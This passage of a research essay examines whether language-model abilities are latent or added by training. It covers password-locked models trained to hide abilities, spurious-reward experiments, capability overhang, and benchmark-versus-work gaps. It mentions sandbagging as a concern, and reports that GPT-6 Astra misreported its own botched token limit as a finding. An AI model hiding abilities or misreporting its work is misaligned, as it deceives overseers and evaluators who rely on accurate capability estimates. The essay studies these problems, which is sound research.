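| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. Problems 548 and 571 fit the idea of a latent ability that appears only with repeated attempts, while Astra could already solve 74 and 126 reliably.

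Astra did not solve most of the other problems. It made 172 attempts at 56 of them, about three per problem, and all failed, so by the rule of three its average success rate on these was probably below 2%. A few might still be solvable with more attempts, since a problem that Astra solves a third of the time would go unsolved in three attempts about 30% of the time. But probably no more than two or three of the 56 are like that.

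Selecting a correct attempt is almost perfectly reliable here because the checker accepts only valid proofs. However, having to write proofs in a form it can check makes the task harder. OpenAI's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines to write in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Astra may have found correct arguments that it couldn't formalize within the budget, so these scores could understate its mathematical ability.

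Better tools don't always help. Adamczewski and Bloom gave the models helper agents, a memory and an offline library of 476,000 papers. On a related benchmark, neither the more elaborate agent nor the library improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. The large effect on ARC-AGI-3 probably came from removing a specific obstacle, so the same can't be expected from every harness improvement.

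Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions may have come from other models and much larger budgets, so they don't show what Astra would have solved with more attempts.

A model's capability may sometimes go unnoticed because nobody has tried the model on the right problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the public Claude Fable model reproduced about half of ten new results from Astra within 24 hours. He says it had only a generic prompt and no internet access. If he is right, an existing model could already have produced several of the results. But he works for a competitor, and it was much easier to choose the problems knowing that an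 AI could solve them.

### Why written reasoning adds computation

A longer chain of thought also lets a model do calculations that it can't finish while producing a single token. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all of these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which run one after another, though each does a lot of work in parallel. A model with 60 layers therefore has to fit any calculation it completes before the next token into 60 sequential steps. Once it writes a token, it can read that token back in and build on the result, so a chain of 100,000 tokens allows up to six million sequential steps.

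Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a size that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, concludes that essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought in this class. With a chain whose length can grow as a power of the input's length, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the chain's length, it can simulate any computer program.

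The usual proof treats the written text as the computer's memory. The transformer records the computer's current state and stored data in its tokens, and each new stretch of text carries out one step of the program. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes the link between length and power more exact. A chain of T steps has roughly the power of T connected shallow circuits.

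*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers remain inside TC⁰ if the chain's length grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, because a shallow circuit could check every possible chain in parallel. With two possible tokens per step, there are only 1,024 chains of 10 steps, but about 10³⁰ chains of 100 steps.

Many short attempts can't always replace a long one. Mirtaheri and colleagues study a puzzle with two separate paths through a network whose points have shuffled labels. The model is given a starting point and two possible endpoints, and must say which endpoint is on the same path as the start. In their simplified model of reasoning, each step looks up one point's neighbors. If each path has length 20, 19 lookups always solve the puzzle, while 9 or fewer do no better than random guessing.

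If a model guesses at random on a puzzle with two possible answers, a majority vote among its attempts will be right only half the time, however many attempts it makes. But a handful of attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, so pass@k would approach 100% even though the model has learned nothing about the puzzle. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested voting among answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a related puzzle. They found a range in which a small cut in the length of each reasoning chain required a large increase in the number of chains to compensate.

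A transformer compares each new token with the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the chain's length. One chain of 100,000 tokens needs about 100 times as many comparisons as 100 chains of 1,000 tokens. On puzzles like this one, the long chain can still be the better use of computation.

Experiments generally agree with the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) finds that written reasoning helped only on tasks thought to require many steps in a row, and not on tasks inside TC⁰. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2% after researchers fine-tuned it to answer without intermediate steps.

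The theory relies on the widely held but unproven assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it. It also concerns inputs of unbounded length, so a real model may still solve small versions of a hard problem in one pass. The theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### The model or the model with its budget

If a model can solve a problem only after writing 100,000 tokens, it isn't obvious whether the ability belongs to the model or to the model together with its budget. One reason to credit the model is that the same budget may not help a different one. All five models in the Erdős test had at least $300 per problem, and only Astra solved any. We also usually credit a mathematician with an ability even if she needs paper and a month to use it.

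On the other hand, the theory implies that for some problems the network can't do the calculation without the written text, which makes the text part of the computation. People with different budgets can also get very different results from the same weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, therefore suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute limit. They describe a case in which extra inference-time compute let a 4-billion-parameter model match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini.

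Goemans and colleagues call improvements from inference-time compute and harnesses "non-model gains". The term is a useful reminder that these gains can appear after a model's release, when its developer has finished testing it. But it obscures how much the gains depend on the model. GPT-4, for example, made poor use of longer reasoning.

As with repeated attempts, it is more practical to state the budget along with the ability. Astra could disprove Erdős problem 1 for $405, and arguing about whether the ability was really there at $300 would achieve little. Someone who wants an early warning of what AI can do should set the budget high. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) likewise argues that tests of the frontier should measure what an agent can do with enough resources to get past incidental failures. Someone choosing a model for everyday work needs to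 know its average performance at an ordinary price.

Stating the budget doesn't settle whether an ability was latent when training changes how well the model uses that budget. Suppose a base model's reasoning becomes incoherent after a few thousand tokens, and reinforcement learning teaches it to stay coherent for 100,000. If no prompt or sampling method within the same budget could have done this for the base model, the training added every ability that requires such a long chain of thought. For responses of about 700 tokens, power sampling matched most of the benefit of training, but Karan and Du capped responses at 3,072 tokens, so they didn't test whether it would work on chains of 100,000.

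## Experiments that separate latent from added abilities

Test scores can rise by the same amount whether later training brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Researchers could distinguish the two cases if they knew what the model had learned in pretraining, but for most models nobody does. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) attributes much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning to this problem, since nobody can list the basic skills that a ready-made model learned from web-scale text. Researchers have therefore designed experiments in which they know either what the model could do beforehand or how much the training could have taught it.

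### Abilities hidden on purpose

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, took models that had an ability and trained them to show it only when the prompt contained a password. Each model learned to imitate strong answers when given the password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model, usually one with a billion parameters. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could test the model with the password.

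In these experiments, a model counts as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French-English dictionary, because that would supply the ability.

When a task called for a long answer, such as a computer program, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because long answers are more informative and harder to memorize. A choice among four options carries at most 2 bits of information, while a 200-token program probably carries a few hundred.

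Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored hidden performance in the others, and training on some MMLU subjects usually helped with the rest, even when each group of subjects had its own password. This transfer is a useful sign that an ability was latent, because a few hundred science questions can't raise a model's history score by teaching it history.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama-7B but often scored well below what they scored with the password, however many answers they trained on. Someone with only those demonstrations would have underestimated what the models could do.

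Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without any good demonstrations. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts, and they repeated this 50 times. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining code errors. It did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

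The mathematical ability was already in the weights, and the password would have brought it out immediately. So when reinforcement learning fails to produce an ability, that is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Repeated failure in sampling is also weak evidence, because a locked model could fail thousands of attempts without the password and then improve sharply after one demonstration.

The models may have been easy to unlock because they were locked by fine-tuning, which more fine-tuning could undo. To check this, the researchers trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, with the password rule included from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but the amount was still small.

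Naturally latent abilities may be harder to elicit than ones hidden on purpose. In the main experiments, researchers had usually trained the strong behavior specifically for the task before hiding it, so it was probably easy to recover. A single demonstration can therefore be enough in a favorable case, but other cases may need more.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) introduced a harder version of this test using circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a task unless the password is present. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from both circuit-broken and ordinary password-locked models. Steering, or adding a chosen pattern to the network's internal signals, did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the circuit-broken models, so an evaluator who tried only prompts and steering would have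 concluded that those models couldn't program.

### Training too small to teach a skill

Locked models show how a latent ability responds to training. That response can serve as a test only if we know that a missing ability would respond differently. One approach is to use too little training to teach the ability.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* takes this approach to an extreme. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. As the number of trained parameters increased, the share of the gap closed fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The pattern held across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, and when the models got more inference-time compute.

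A hundred parameters can hold 200 bytes, or 1,600 bits, however many examples the training uses. Matching 1,000 French words to the right 1,000 English words takes about 8,500 bits, so a model that had never seen French could not learn those pairs by training only a hundred parameters. A model that already knew the pairs could learn to translate when asked, because that requires little more than choosing a behavior it already has.

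But 1,600 bits is enough for some kinds of learning. Choosing three skills in order from a list of 1,000 takes only about 30 bits, so a model could learn to chain three familiar skills in a new way by changing very few parameters. This test would classify the resulting ability as latent, though researchers who regard new combinations as new abilities would disagree.

Answer formats can also make gains hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a test but scores only 30% because the checker can't parse half of its answers. If full fine-tuning raises the score to 70%, learning the format alone accounts for 30 of the 40 points gained. This is still elicitation, but of a trivial kind. Donoway and colleagues show with simple models that learning a format produces an early change distinct from learning the ability, so researchers may learn little about the rest of a gain from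 its first part.

They also propose a more general measure, excess description length, that doesn't depend on restricting the number of parameters. It estimates how many bits of useful structure a model takes from its training examples:

1. Before each example, the model predicts the label, and the researchers record how many bits the correct label costs under that prediction.
2. The model trains on the example and moves to the next.
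3. At the end, the researchers add up the costs and subtract what the finished model would still need to encode the same number of labels.

In a made-up case with 1,000 yes-or-no labels, two models could both end with a loss of 0.1 bits per label after learning very different amounts. The first model's loss is 1 bit on each of the first five labels and 0.1 bits on each one after that. The second model's loss falls steadily from 1 bit at the beginning to 0.1 bits at the end. A third model trains on coin flips and never improves.

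| Training | Total cost during training | Cost for the finished model | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings out a latent ability | 104.5 bits | 100 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Teaches the ability gradually | 550 bits | 100 bits | 450 bits |
| Uses random labels | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

The third model may memorize the coin flips it has seen, but that doesn't help it predict new ones. The first model shows why the speed of learning is more informative than the final score. But a model can also learn a new rule from very little data if the rule is simple enough. Donoway and colleagues note that a single example can sometimes remove many bits of uncertainty about the rule.

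*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Its controlled experiments link the size of the measure to whether a model had relevant knowledge before training. Without this evidence, the measure would show only that some tasks take longer to learn than others.

### Rewards that carry no information

If a model improves when its training signal contains no information about the task, the signal can't have taught it the task. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with several poor substitutes. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with all of them:

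| What the reward favored | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| The most common answer among 64 attempts by the original model | 27.1 points |
| Answers known to be wrong | 24.1 points |
| Answers chosen by coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

The coin-flip result is the most revealing because random rewards have no connection to what the model wrote, yet they still produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The other two rewards carry some information, since a wrong answer can be close to the right one and a reward for boxing an answer at least teaches the format.

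One behavior that training brought out was writing Python. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its responses and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of these answers right. The paper gives its accuracy on the other responses as both 28.0% and 35.0%, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score. During training with coin-flip rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

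Shao and colleagues tested whether this change mattered by making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose by 15 points without any training, about 70% of the gain from coin flips. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. It also hurt the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, which does better when it reasons in words. When training improved Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from problems on which it stopped writing code.

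However, code explains only part of the gains. When the researchers rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B disappeared. But rewarding wrong answers under the same restriction helped as much on MATH-500 as it had without the restriction. The researchers suggest that training also brought out other useful habits, such as less repetition.

Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, mostly gained little or got worse with uninformative rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards. Uninformative rewards can help only when the base model already has a better method that training happens to favor.

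### Why coin flips have any effect

With coin-flip rewards, the updates that raise a token's probability and those that lower it should cancel out on average. They don't fully cancel, which Shao and colleagues trace to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that discourages any one update from changing a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of how clipping affects random updates. If a token starts with a probability of 50%, clipping sets limits at 40% and 60%. Random updates usually stay between them, so there is little overall effect. If the token starts at 85%, the upper limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit matters, and it pushes the probability back up. Over many updates, tokens that are already likely tend to become more likely.

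When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer produced the same rise in code use and accuracy over 650 training steps. But some runs without clipping still improved by chance, while others got worse. A single successful run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence, especially if the researchers choose which checkpoint to report after seeing the scores.

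Wu and colleagues argue that these rewards mostly brought out memorized answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

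A follow-up experiment used arithmetic problems generated from random numbers and operations, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Exact answers often had many decimal places, so a response earned partial credit for being close. On problems with five or ten steps, training with accurate rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined performance.

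With correct rewards, the model's average reward exceeded its best reward in 16 attempts before training. This is some evidence of an added ability, though 16 attempts is a small number. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not pass that mark even with correct rewards, so the result probably depends on how good a model already is at single steps.

Even with contamination, coin flips brought out something latent, because a memorized answer is also in the model before training. But the latent ability may then be recall rather than mathematical skill. If the 21-point gain came from hidden mathematical skill, it should carry over to new problems. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that the substitute rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and that correct rewards did clearly better.

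*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that particular layers inside the network trigger the switch to memorized answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but this would also include any question that the model had learned to solve.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, which contamination in Qwen's mathematics models can't explain. They calculate that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. It does make a model's output less varied, but they find that this isn't enough to improve performance. Their experiments included distilled models, so they may not directly contradict the weak results that Shao and colleagues got with other Llama models. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute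 the reported gains to quirks of the algorithms and evaluations and find that random rewards can make reasoning worse.

A low starting score can also exaggerate the gain from training. Wu and colleagues saw the template problem described at the start in larger Qwen base models, and much of the apparent gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B only made up for it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make the related objection that training should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, since these are easy to try.

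Random rewards are more useful as a control than as an estimate of how much reinforcement learning elicits in general. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using them this way and testing on several model families. If a new method raises a model's score by 25 points and random rewards raise it by 20, the method itself accounts for only about 5 points of the gain.

### Models pretrained for the experiment

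Zhang and colleagues also controlled the pretraining. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams showing how quantities depend on each other, so they could set the exact number of operations in each problem. They could also present the same calculation in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems.

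In the main experiment, pretraining included problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and measured how many problems it solved within 128 attempts. They counted an attempt only if the answer and every reasoning step were correct, which excludes lucky guesses.

For problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the model's score with one attempt but never its score with 128 attempts. For longer problems, training on 11 to 14 operations raised the 128-attempt score by up to 42%. The score rose even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard was less effective. Zhang and colleagues call the useful range of difficulty the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

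This may explain why the large-k studies disagree. Many problems in mathematics and coding benchmarks resemble ones that were common in the base model's pretraining data, so reinforcement learning has little left to add. Studies that use unfamiliar synthetic tasks leave more for it to add.

The gains could still come from the model performing familiar operations more reliably, as in the earlier multi-step examples. In that case, the base model might have solved many of the same problems if given far more than 128 attempts.

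A second experiment tested how much a model needs to know before reinforcement learning can help. During pretraining, the models saw problems with up to 20 operations in one setting. In a second setting they saw only the simplest problems, with 2 operations, and the amount varied by model. All the models then got the same reinforcement learning, half of it in the second setting.

Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when examples of the second setting made up none of the pretraining data or only 0.1% of it. When they made up 1%, the trained model could solve problems with up to 20 operations in that setting, and the gain at 128 attempts reached 60%. If the share refers to tokens, 1% is still about 100 million tokens.

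The model with no exposure to the second setting is a control that studies of ready-made models lack. Its failure shows that this training could not teach the skill from nothing, but it doesn't show that the successful models already had the complete ability, since they had seen only two-operation problems in that setting. In their correct solutions to easier problems, the models mostly reused structures from the first setting. On harder problems they produced more new structures, especially after enough exposure to the second setting in pretraining.

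Zhang and colleagues also tested midtraining, using the same kind of problems as for reinforcement learning. With total computing power held constant, midtraining plus reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. They also cite earlier work in which Llama models midtrained on structured reasoning responded to reinforcement learning about as well as stronger Qwen models. Differences in midtraining could partly explain why random rewards help some model families and not others.

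These are the clearest causal results on the question, since the researchers knew exactly what data the models were trained on. But the models were tiny and trained only on arithmetic problems. A frontier model is trained on many subjects, and data that looks unrelated to a missing skill may teach it a substitute.

### Tests and how they can mislead

The experiments suggest several tests that researchers can use on other models:

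| Test | If the ability was latent | If later training added it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample the earlier model many times | It succeeds within the stated number of attempts | It keeps failing, while the trained model succeeds | Lucky guesses count as successes, and a poor prompt can hide an ability |
| Train very few parameters, or use very few examples | Most of the gain appears | The gain needs far more training | Learning a format can look like a large gain, and new combinations of known skills may need few bits |
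| Reward the model at random | Much of the gain may appear | Only informative rewards help | The benchmark may have leaked, or random rewards may fail to favor the latent behavior |
| Give the same training to a control model that never saw the skill | The control stays far behind | The control catches up | The control may lack something the skill depends on |
| Test unfamiliar combinations of known skills | The earlier model can combine them within the budget | Only the trained model can | Similar combinations may be in the pretraining data, or slips in single steps may cause the failures |
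| Cross old and new base models with old and new post-training | The new base model does well with either post-training, and the old one with neither | The new post-training works on both base models | The gain may need both changes, or the new post-training may bring out something latent in the old base model |

These tests can disagree about the same model. A sampling test would probably miss the ability in the locked mathematics models, yet a few good demonstrations restored it. The positive result should then count for more, provided the demonstrations were too few to teach the skill.

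Crossing base models with post-training, known as a factorial design, is the most direct way to find out which stage was responsible for an improvement. It requires four versions of the model. In a hypothetical example, they might score as follows:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 20% | 40% |
| New base model | 35% | 75% |

The new base model alone adds 15 points and the new post-training alone adds 20, but together they add 55. The remaining 20 points require both. If a developer upgraded the base model first, pretraining would seem to contribute 15 points and post-training 40. In the opposite order, post-training would seem to contribute 20 and pretraining 35. If the developer released only the first and last versions, outsiders could measure only the total gain of 55 points.

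Even the full grid leaves some ambiguity. If the new post-training raises the old base model's score, it may have added an ability or brought out one that the old post-training missed. To tell which, researchers would have to add one of the other tests, such as sampling the old base model thousands of times on the problems it solved only after the new post-training.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to such a design. They varied the reinforcement learning while holding pretraining constant, then did the reverse. But the two experiments used different problems and different pretraining data, so their results can't be combined into a single grid of pretraining and reinforcement learning conditions.

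## How much untapped ability remains in current models

Researchers often call the latent ability in today's models a capability overhang. The phrase can mean ability that nobody has yet brought out of a model, or ability that anyone could use now but few people do. Suppose a model could handle 80 of an office's 100 regular tasks with the best possible prompts and tools. With the methods people know today it can handle 60, and the staff give it 15. The undiscovered ability is then 20 tasks and the unused ability is 45. Better elicitation methods would reduce the 20, while the staff could eliminate the 45 by changing how they work.

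Some of the untapped ability in current models is known but unused. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, and that Epoch AI now partly automates that step. An organization that still draws all such charts by hand could catch up without learning anything new about the model. Undiscovered ability is much harder to measure, because nobody can list all the untried methods.

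### The case for a large store

People took years to learn what GPT-3 could do. About two years after its release, Kojima and colleagues found how much eight worked examples improved its scores on simple word problems. Those who believe in a large overhang expect current models to have similar undiscovered abilities. Developers rush to build the next model before they have finished exploring the last one, and few researchers go back to old models. In three years, people will probably know prompts, sampling methods and harnesses that would improve the models of 2026, even if nobody can describe them today.

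This argument makes it very likely that some ability remains undiscovered, but it is little help in estimating how much. Hardly anyone had experience with prompting in 2020, so large gains were easy to find. Many more people look for them now, and the easiest gains tend to be found first.

Goemans and colleagues give more specific reasons to expect a lot of untapped ability. They divide the gains that come from outside a model into three types. "Inference gain" comes from using more computation on each task. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. "Systems gain" comes from harnesses, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Here they cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and became the first language-model agent to discover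 a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. "Asset gain" comes from resources that the model's developer doesn't have, such as classified data.

They also argue that basic tools add less as models improve, while complex setups with many tools and steps can add more. If they are right, a better base model can increase the amount of untapped ability even as people use up the easy gains. Once someone publishes the method for building a good harness, others can freely copy it, so one group's discovery can quickly change what everyone can do with a model.

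However, only some of these gains come from latent ability. A model that uses classified data to design something dangerous is relying on information it didn't have before, and narrow fine-tuning can teach a new skill. The examples of inference and systems gain are better evidence of latent ability, but they are individual successes that don't show how much untapped ability a typical model has.

### Whether reinforcement learning has already used it up

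Skeptics reply that developers have been bringing out latent ability on a huge scale since GPT-4. Because reinforcement learning directly rewards a model for succeeding, it should already have found most of the ability that is easy to reach, at least on the kinds of tasks developers train on and with the amount of reasoning they allow during training. They conclude that the amount of untapped ability has shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, although models have become far more capable.

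Messy tasks are the obvious exception, because developers have no automatic way to check the results. The skeptics suggest a rough limit on how much ability could be hidden there:

1. Measure how well the model does on tasks that developers can train it on, such as programming.
2. Assume that ideal elicitation would make it about as good at messy tasks of similar difficulty, but no better.
3. Subtract its current score on the messy tasks.

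If a model completes 80% of programming tasks that take a person two hours, but only 45% of planning tasks of the same length, better elicitation could add at most about 35 percentage points in planning. Skeptics find limits like this fairly reassuring, because people already know what the model can do at programming and have had time to prepare for it.

The premise about trained tasks is roughly right for solutions that a model already produces now and then. It is weaker for rare solutions, because reinforcement learning can't reward what the model never produces. Even after GRPO training, the small Qwen model in Yue and colleagues' experiments solved far more problems with 256 attempts than with one. Frontier developers train for much longer, so their models may have less untapped ability. The premise also applies only to the budget used in training. Some skeptics guess that spending far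 more on each task could show what models will do cheaply in 6 to 12 months.

Matching tasks by difficulty is a bigger problem. The time a person needs is a convenient measure, but some tasks that are slow for people may be easy for a language model. For example, pretraining encourages a model to infer who wrote an anonymous paragraph, since the author's identity helps predict the next word. A model could be far better at this than at any programming task that takes a person equally long, in which case its programming score would not show the upper limit of this ability. Nobody has shown that models have many valuable abilities of this kind, but the skeptics' calculation would miss any that exist.

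It would also fail if a model held back on only some tasks, as the password-locked models did. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) among his concerns about OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Skeptics also argue that outside testers often gain less from months of work on a harness than from waiting half a year for the developers' next release. This suggests that developers are better at elicitation than outsiders. But the next release may include a better base model as well as better post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much untapped ability remained in the old model.

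The limit is probably a reasonable guide to a model's average performance on ordinary work. It is much less reassuring about a single dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because one overlooked method would be enough to unlock it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw them if someone finds that method later.

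### Benchmarks and real work

Models do much worse on real jobs than their benchmark scores suggest, and someone who believes that much ability remains untapped could treat that gap as a rough measure of it. In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results against the standards it sets for its employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65%.

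Some of the failures came from poor judgment. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of the house style, the model produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

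A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more models. None met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the report to 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, so people outside OpenAI had had little time to learn how to get the best out of it.

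Under the employee standard, a piece of work passes only if everything in it is acceptable. Suppose a task has 20 requirements. A model that meets each one independently 95% of the time would produce fully acceptable work in only 36% of attempts, and it would need to meet each about 97% of the time to succeed in half. A model can therefore fail nearly every task and still be close to passing many of them, although 65% is a long way off.

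Epoch also dropped the basic chart task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could already do it. That makes sense if the aim is to find what models still can't do, but the results therefore understate how much of Epoch's work models can handle.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra don't contradict Epoch's result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The benchmark gives partial credit, so scores can rise a long way before any piece of work is good enough to use without changes. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in three other benchmarks of paid work are well defined and mostly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that a model could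 do a whole job.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds a larger gap in data from inside AI companies. He starts from the time-horizon chart published by METR, which evaluates AI systems. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. Naam estimates that on real tasks inside the companies, this is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

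METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the OpenAI tasks were timed against experts and the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam treats ten as the upper end of this effect, so the true gap is probably more than threefold.

The 80% threshold can also magnify a small problem. Imagine a model with even odds of success on a 16-hour task, 4-to-1 odds on a 4-hour task and 16-to-1 odds on a 1-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is 4 hours. Now suppose that real work adds a fixed chance of failure at every length, because someone left out a document or phrased the request badly:

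| Added chance of failure | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 4 hours |
| 15% | 1 hour |
| 19% | 12 minutes |

The model is equally good at the work itself in all three rows. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and he says the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. But the table shows that an error of a few points in such an adjustment can change the horizon severalfold, so the 33-fold gap doesn't establish a 33-fold difference in ability.

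### Missing ability or missing elicitation

When a model does poorly at real work, it may lack the ability, or it may have an ability that nobody has brought out. One way to distinguish these is to improve the harness without changing the weights. If the ability is latent, the same model should start to succeed, including on tasks the harness's designers never saw. If the ability is missing, a better harness should help little unless it contains part of the solution.

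GPT-6 Astra's failed experiment would be a good test case. A harness could include a general rule to investigate missing outputs before interpreting them. If Astra found its mistake and fixed the token limit with that rule, the ability to run the experiment properly was probably latent. If a person had to tell it which limit to use, the person would be supplying the judgment the test was meant to measure.

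Fable's cluttered chart looks more like a missing ability than an untapped one, because the model already had many good examples to follow. It may also have had trouble judging its own work, which a harness could address by having it look at the finished chart and revise it several times. Without testing this, we can't tell whether the ability is missing.

In one experiment, Claude ran a small shop and made many business mistakes. Anthropic thought better elicitation, through more careful prompts and easier tools, would probably fix many of them. Companies have put far more work into harnesses and training for programming than for shopkeeping, so elicitation is probably further along in programming. But programming may also suit language models better, since programs are text and tests give quick, clear feedback. We therefore can't infer from a model's greater success at programming how well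 it would run a shop after the same amount of work.

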